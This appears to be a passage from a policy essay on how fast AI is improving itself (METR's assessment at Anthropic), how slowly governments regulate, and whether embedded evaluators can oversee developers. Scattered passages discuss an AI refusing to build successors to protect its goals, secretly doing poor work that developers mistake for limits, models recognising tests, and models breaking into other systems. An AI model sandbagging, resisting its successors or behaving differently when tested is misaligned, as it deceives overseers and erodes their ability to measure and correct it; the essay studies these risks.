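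Written protections also need people to enforce them. A court can order a government to pay the dividend, but if the government refuses, the court relies on officials, police officers and the public to take its side. The most valuable clauses may therefore be the ones that keep people in those jobs. These clauses also carry some of the greatest risks, because a rival country with automated forces might gain a military advantage.

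The speed of AI progress still matters because amending a constitution can take years. A slowdown could give people time to write protections before they lose their leverage.

### What would count against the argument

Most of the premises are empirical, including those of Veitch and of Hartzog and Silbey.

| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Institutions serve people largely because they need them | Historical records show that rulers extended rights just as often when they had little need for more workers, taxpayers or soldiers |
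| AI will do almost all human work better or more cheaply | After years of progress, AI is still worse or more expensive in many kinds of work |
| Competition forces companies and states to replace people | Companies and armies that keep people in charge hold their own against those that don't |
| Votes, laws and ownership won't protect people whom nobody needs | A country that lives mainly on AI income keeps free elections and a generous dividend for decades |
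| Failures in the economy, state and culture reinforce one another | Governments raise taxes on AI companies and regulate them more strictly even as the companies grow richer |
| The law can't restrain autonomous AI (Veitch) | Courts regularly stop harmful agents and make somebody pay, even when an agent has no clear owner |
| AI weakens institutions even when it works (Hartzog and Silbey) | Hospitals and courts that use AI heavily keep their staff's skills and the public's trust as well as similar ones that don't |

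Researchers could test some of these premises now by comparing hospitals or studying when past rulers extended the vote. The premise about votes, laws and ownership matters most and is the hardest to test in time. Nobody can observe a country that no longer needs most of its people until one exists, and by then its citizens might be unable to reverse the change.

Whether people losing their influence would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values, which no observation can settle. Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good for people, because they are often selfish and incompetent. "Imagine letting a 10 year old make big decisions!" he writes. The analogy is imperfect because a ten-year-old eventually grows up and takes over, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people would lose their influence permanently.

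## How fast AI is improving itself

If the pace of AI development doubles, regulators who take three years to make a rule will finish it after six years' worth of progress at the old pace. How much faster regulators would have to work, or how much developers would have to slow down, depends on whether the pace has already doubled and whether it will double again.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

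The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on training, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives their conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

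Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade.

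Outsiders can examine one part of the evidence, a benchmark index called AECI. It is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

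The real uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the error in each model's score. Analysts also have to assume how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Other assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may underrate Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

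METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training didn't cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought the biggest factor was hiring. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, without AI it would be about 1.2 times the original pace.

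The exact figure matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold at 2, which it reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that July's models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic has since written in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of 2. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that review, thinks Anthropic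 has already met it. A regulator would struggle to enforce such a threshold while defensible analyses of the same data give both 1.1 and 2.9.

### Anthropic's own figures

In June, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

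In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, employees in informal emoji polls put the gain at about twelve times, though METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually made them about 20 per cent slower. They used much older models, but their misjudgement is a reason to discount any survey that relies on people's own estimates. In a May review, METR (2026) found that a different Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

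The task horizon gives a longer record. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. Anthropic writes that the horizon used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, which raises its yearly growth from a little more than threefold to eightfold. If two months of work is 320 hours, models that started from 12 hours in early 2026 would reach that level around the autumn of 2027 at the faster rate and in late 2028 at the slower one. Development would halt at the two-month level under the proposal in the essay on OpenAI's red line.

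### From faster coding to faster progress

Speeding up one part of a process often just moves the delay to another part. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the speed-up of the whole is:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If AI can do 80 days of a 100-day research project ten times as fast, those 80 days shrink to 8. The other 20 days stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could never go more than five times as fast.

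Amdahl's law may explain how staff can feel twelve times as productive while the company's models improve only twice as fast. If AI makes 55 per cent of the development process twelve times as fast, the whole process runs about twice as fast. Better AI at the same tasks would then add little, because even if it did them instantly, the whole process would run only about 2.2 times as fast. Further acceleration would require AI to take over some of the remaining 45 per cent.

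Some of that remainder is waiting for experiments. One researcher told METR that programming a single idea used to take a day or two, so the team never ran some experiments, and that AI now lets them try many more. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and all the runs share the company's chips.

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the work can't shrink. Research is more flexible, because a team with plenty of programmers and few chips can run smaller experiments or check its code more carefully before a long run. Economists often model this with a Cobb-Douglas function, in which labour and compute can partly replace each other. If the two count equally, ten times the labour with the same compute gives about 3.2 times the output, a hundred times gives ten times, and there is no ceiling. Much of the disagreement about the next few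 years is about which formula describes AI research better.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used the Cobb-Douglas function to estimate how much more productive researchers become when they produce eight times as much code. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, each researcher's output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI also needs nearly two lines to do what a person does in one, the multiplier falls to about 2. Kwa's guess is 2.5. He then accounts for compute, which he treats as slightly less than half of what research needs. On that assumption, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research overall about 1.8 times as fast, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its speed.

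Judgement about what to try next may also limit how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic tested this by taking 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, showing Claude the work up to that point, and asking for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. Claude did much worse on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, with its suggestion preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

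In another Anthropic project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible, compared with the 23 per cent two human researchers had closed in a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

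### One change of speed or a steepening curve

A doubled pace could be a new steady speed or the early part of a curve that keeps getting steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares the two by fitting eight kinds of curve to past results and checking how well each predicts later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including the task horizon. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for older models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which first came out in 2024, work through a problem step by step before answering. Several steepening curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a growth rate.

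Progress hadn't sped up on the fourth measure, a set of programming problems called WeirdML that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. But Anthropic writes that every ability it can measure "has so far followed the same curve". Epoch and Anthropic agree that AI is improving faster than before, but Anthropic presents this as part of the case that AI is speeding up its own development, while Epoch links it to a change in how companies train models. Epoch also warns that the speed-up may be limited to subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers.

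The same explanation could account for METR's finding. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a comment thread that its pseudonymous author still updates, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024. Nobody attributed this to AI agents, because they weren't yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This might also help explain why METR's figure drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer, since OpenAI's speed-up falls inside the earlier period that METR used for comparison.

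METR's guess that AI causes 80 per cent of the current speed-up contradicts this, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that scores for unreleased models rule out a one-time jump because they show that progress has stayed fast. This is a good argument against the view that Anthropic got lucky with one model, but not against nostalgebraist, who also expects progress to stay at the faster rate.

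### Forecasts from one year to several decades

Cotra works backwards from METR's doubling to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. If half of the company's progress normally comes from more training compute and half from better methods, methods must now be improving three times as fast for the total to double, because compute is still growing at its old rate. Better methods take labour and compute for experiments. If these count equally in a Cobb-Douglas function, three times the output from the same compute requires nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts today's figure at about ten, and compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

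Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Her tenfold estimate of researcher productivity is close to what staff reported in the October polls, but those polls are weak evidence. Under Kwa's version of the formula, researchers need to be only 3.5 times as productive for the same doubling. Cotra and Kwa are both careful and work at the same organisation, so a forecast that compounds a present-day figure they disagree on this much deserves little confidence. But recent forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year.

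Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that Cotra's extrapolation combines. He now expects AI to take over all AI research sooner, but he is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating without more chips. That would require better models to supply more research labour, the labour to produce more research, and the research to produce still better models. METR's report greatly strengthened his belief in the first link. It changed his view of the second only a little, because a doubling without a compute shortage doesn't show that a tenfold speed-up would avoid one. Some methods may also work only in larger models, which need more chips to train. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

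The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much longer wait. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he doubts that AI could improve explosively through software alone, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

Salvaggio questions what "self" means in self-improvement. METR's findings give him some support, since they mainly concern AI helping people do research.

### Salib's argument that AI may not build successors

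Most of these forecasts assume that an AI able to build a more capable successor would do so. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that it might refuse. People fear a more capable AI because it might have different goals and they might be unable to stop it. An AI with goals of its own would have the same reason to fear its successor. Unless it could reliably pass on its goals, building the successor could prevent it from achieving them.

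The argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals, understands the danger and sees its successor as separate from itself. Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which is building Claude's successors, and this suggests that at least one of these conditions doesn't hold yet. Refusing to build a successor also might not help the AI. If Anthropic is going to train the next model anyway, an AI that cares about its goals may do better by helping and trying to influence the result. An AI could also resist by secretly doing poor work, which developers might mistake for a natural limit on progress.

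### Measurements that would separate the forecasts

By the end of 2027, several measurements should favour one reading over the others.

| Measurement | If AI keeps accelerating its own progress | If there was one change of speed, or a ceiling is near |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AECI scores | Rise at well over twice the old rate | Keep rising at about twice the old rate, or slow down |
| Other developers' scores | Speed up again as their agents do more research | Show no second speed-up |
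| Progress at companies short of chips | Continues to accelerate | Falls behind progress at companies with plenty |
| Results on tests such as WeirdML | Start to accelerate too | Stay on their old trend |
| Claude's suggestions where the researcher had already chosen well | Win far more than 20 per cent of comparisons | Still win about 20 per cent |

Other developers' scores would be the best test of nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI has had reasoning models since 2024 and can't get the same benefit twice. Results from outside the companies would also help, and METR has begun to examine public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security for signs that AI has increased the rate of discovery. Evaluators could test Salib's argument by comparing how well a model works on its own successor with how well it does equally hard work on something else.

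A company could best measure how much of the speed-up AI causes by randomly choosing which projects can use it. METR recently tried to run this kind of trial with programmers, but too many were unwilling to work without AI.

The remaining difficulty is that models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. They increasingly get near-perfect scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview's task horizon at "at least" 16 hours because METR's tasks couldn't measure much beyond that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warned that the abilities AI research depends on are also getting harder to measure. Longer tests are expensive. Timing one person on each of fifty two-month tasks would mean paying for more than eight years of skilled work.

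## How fast governments have acted on AI

Anthropic estimates that the task horizon now doubles about every four months. One way to judge a government's speed is to count the doublings that pass while it makes a rule. The table counts from the first published proposal to the date officials could first enforce the rule. Dates in the European rows come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline*.

| Law | First proposal | Enacted | Enforceable from | Months | Doublings |
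|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026 | 63 | 16 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 | 79 | 20 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 5.5 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Counted from signing | July 2026 | January 2027 | More than 5 | More than 1 |
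| China's generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 | 1 |

California's row understates how long the state took to act, because SB 53 followed a broader safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The state took 23 months, or nearly six doublings, counting from that earlier bill's introduction in February 2024.

### What the laws require

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test the model and order changes. It can also fine the developer €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the worst cases it can take a model off the European market. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers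 related to AI Act obligations* explains that its AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to talk to companies first and may use its powers if talks aren't enough.

Most of the Act's penalty provisions took effect in August 2025, a year before those for general-purpose models, but DLA Piper (2025) warned that it was unclear how countries without their own enforcement rules would apply them.

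The three American state laws are similar. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois adds annual independent audits starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A $1 million fine would matter mainly for the publicity to a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, which the EU could fine up to $600 million.

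China's measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public. These companies must use lawfully obtained training data and keep forbidden political content out of the answers. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Officials punish violations under older laws on cybersecurity and data, and can suspend a service. The measures don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a Chinese company like Larkspur could use its best model in-house without breaking them.

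### What the count of doublings means

Sixteen doublings over the EU's 63 months would turn a one-second task into one of about 18 hours. But the task horizon used to double every seven months, and at that rate it would have doubled only nine times, turning a one-second task into one of less than nine minutes. The pace changed during the period, so the true number of doublings is between nine and sixteen.

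The count matters most for rules that depend on what a model can do. It matters little for SB 53's whistleblower protection, which is as useful to an engineer whose company builds models for one-minute tasks as to one whose company builds models for month-long tasks. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent also remains relevant as models improve, even though the images become more convincing.

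Counting doublings also treats all the time spent legislating as wasted. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. If the EU had passed it within a year, legislators would have had to start again once ChatGPT appeared. The long negotiations gave them time to add those rules.

For rules that do depend on capability, how long they take to revise is more informative than how long they took to pass. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold after an objection period of three to six months. Even with some months of drafting first, a revision would take two or three doublings rather than sixteen.

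### How the EU postponed its own deadlines

The AI Act's longest list of duties concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose staff or police use in investigations. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for systems built into products. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, as part of a larger package to simplify digital law. Legislators separated the AI part and passed it quickly, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

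Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. Systems built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission's first draft. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time, and the new law gave the AI Office more systems to supervise.

The delay had mostly practical causes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes it to late technical standards and the late creation of national bodies to supervise companies and assess their systems. The standards would have told companies how to comply, so without them companies faced duties whose details were unfinished. The Commission had asked two European standards organisations for the standards in May 2023, a year before the Act passed, and set a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research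 Service (2025).

The postponement took just over eight months. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, called it proof that "Europe can act with unity, ambition and speed", in a press release carried in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, though the law's main effect was to give companies another 12 to 16 months. The same law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. That ban took effect in December 2026, about a year after the Commission published the bill. The EU can evidently pass a new AI rule fairly quickly when most of its members agree and the rule needs no technical standard.

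### The order of 12 June 2026

The fastest action by any of these governments came from the US Commerce Department. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards that block access to most of Mythos's hacking abilities. Three days later, the department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

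Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models off for everyone, and did so that evening. Its older models stayed available. The letter gave no details of the government's concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). From conversations with officials, the company understood that someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could also find them.

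The government never published the order, its reasons or the law it relied on. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, lawyers identify the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The act lets the Commerce Department send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends these letters to companies that sell chips or chip-making equipment to China.

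Just Security accepts that these letters are an established tool but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. A typical letter names a few foreign customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner in the world, for products that had been under no export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter an escalation in the use of export controls. It is also hard to see how a method for finding minor software flaws relates to weapons of mass destruction, although officials may have had evidence that they didn't share.

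The department's reason for singling out Anthropic was also unclear. The company was already in a dispute with the government because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that a company which keeps advertising its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it sooner or later. Nobody outside the government can settle this without seeing its reasons for the order.

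A company would normally demand them in court. But the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from notice-and-comment requirements and from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court, which is a large part of why the department could act so fast. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that takes much longer than a few days.

Anthropic negotiated instead. In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the order, 18 days after issuing it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could restore the restrictions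 if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

These terms resemble a licence, but no legislature debated them and they bind only one company. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process needn't have been much slower. By Anthropic's account, the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so officials with a statutory power to object could have done so then, before the model had hundreds of millions of users.

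### Voluntary review and a voluntary accord

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that appeared to rule out this kind of control. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated 2 June, gives agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer offers the model to other trusted partners. Agencies must also create a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, rather than the federal AI testing centre under the Commerce Secretary, decides which models are capable enough to count.

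The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. That limit applies only to the powers created by this section, so it didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using an older law ten days later. Once the department had used that law, voluntary review became harder to refuse. That same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal".

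The May draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days with each model, according to Tech Policy Press. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed 12 days later cut the limit to 30 days.

Agencies had a draft framework ready for companies to review on 4 August, only a few days after the deadline, but the White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some critics called it effectively a licensing system, which worried smaller developers who hadn't seen the rules. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill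 to create a public federal framework, wanted the work moved to a civilian agency where people could question it (Nolan, 2026).

By late September several developers had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The White House answered with an agreement instead of a rule. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

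- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

These are sensible measures, and banks have long used a similar arrangement. But the accord creates no legal duty, sets no deadline and names nobody outside the company who must receive the auditor's findings. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text does leave open the possibility of making the measures law later.

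Trump signed another executive order on the same day. It replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but the new name gives the government no new power over developers.

### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission has the legal powers that the accord lacks, and the break-ins gave it an early reason to use them. By mid-October its AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to a Euronews report discussed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

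If it does, it will have opened the cases about four months, or one more doubling, after gaining its powers. That is quick for a competition or privacy case, but an investigation can last for years.

The Commission may also lack the authority. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. The Act excludes the testing and development of a model before its release, but not tests in real-world conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic could say that they meant to test their models in a closed environment. The Commission could reply that a test takes place in real-world conditions once the model breaks into a real company's computers, whatever its developer intended. If the companies are right, the EU spent five years obtaining powers that don't cover the incidents that most alarmed people in 2026, and legislators would have to amend the Act.

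### Procedure or political choice

Procedure accounts for only part of these delays. The EU spent almost 32 months negotiating the AI Act and almost 8 more on final votes, signature and publication. Legislators chose to make the remaining 24 months a waiting period, to give companies time to comply and the Commission time to hire experts. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act about three months after it was introduced. The governor then took six months to negotiate changes and sign it, and the final version gave companies another year to comply.

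Cutting such waiting periods would help, but not enough to keep pace with AI. Without its 24-month wait, the AI Act would still have taken 39 months, nearly ten doublings at the current rate. The late standards are the clearest case of a delay that political will alone couldn't have prevented, because experts had to write them. China avoided much of this delay because one regulator drafted the measures and didn't have to persuade a parliament. It still allowed a month for public comment and then softened the draft, dropping a set of fines, so consultation can have some effect without taking years.

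Washington's record is more a result of choice. Trump decided to wait when he cancelled the signing, and Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, although it can act very fast when it wants to. On 20 September 2008, during the financial crisis, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad loans from banks. Its three-page draft barred any court from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected an amended bill on 29 September, and Congress passed another on 3 October. In those two weeks, legislators removed the ban on court review and added a special inspector general and an oversight panel.

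Congress therefore took less time to pass a reviewable law in 2008 than the Commerce Department took to lift an unreviewed order in 2026. The comparison favours Congress in one respect, because handing out money needs fewer technical standards than testing a model. Legislators in 2008 could also see the emergency. The Dow Jones share index fell by about 7 per cent on the day the House rejected the bill, and by the end of the week enough members had changed their votes to pass it. Legislators get no such warning of a dangerous model that only its developer's staff use.

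## Whether overseers can see and understand what AI developers build

To warn legislators about a dangerous model that only its developer's staff use, an outsider would need access to the company's records and the skill to understand them. Even when a law forces the company to open its records, it can't make inspectors understand a system that reasons better than they do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

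Until recently, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on company procedures that a tester who receives only the model can't see, such as whether monitoring covers every agent that staff use. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

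Embedded evaluators are meant to fill these gaps. In October 2026, Anthropic brought in six people from METR, the non-profit that later estimated how fast the company was progressing. The six have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems as well as the company does.

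OpenAI's Sam Altman promised similar access in September, but the company's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with its own subject. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

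The fourth assessor, Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member involved, decides whether to grant them further access if they ask, and can request redactions. Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the public has hardly any other way to learn about those models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

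Apollo's assessors can talk freely only to employees on an approved list, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it some other way, though they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained to NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

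### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. American examiners have powers that no AI evaluator has.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | US bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses them | Anthropic | OpenAI | The government |
| What they can see | Internal tools and systems, much as staff do | Selected models and records, and approved employees | All the bank's affairs, and they can question its officers under oath |
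| What the public learns | METR's findings, minus redactions | The assessors' findings, minus redactions | Very little, because examination reports are confidential |
| What they can do about a danger | Report it | Report it, and complain to a board committee | Their agency can order changes, fine the bank and remove its managers |
| If the company stops cooperating | They lose access | They lose access | Obstructing an examination is a crime |

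Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit.

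But legal powers don't guarantee good oversight. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems but were slow to force it to fix them. Depositors learned about the warnings only after the collapse. METR can't order Anthropic to fix anything, but it can tell the public about a problem while there is still time to act.

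How to pay evaluators is a further difficulty. METR accepts no money for its risk assessments, though companies give it free use of their models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. National banks already pool funding in this way by paying compulsory fees to the agency that examines them, and they can't threaten to hire another.

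### What METR couldn't publish

METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions of its November assessment, but Anthropic decided which non-public evidence readers could see. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. According to Brinsa, METR worked from records and interviews and never tried Anthropic's unreleased models itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

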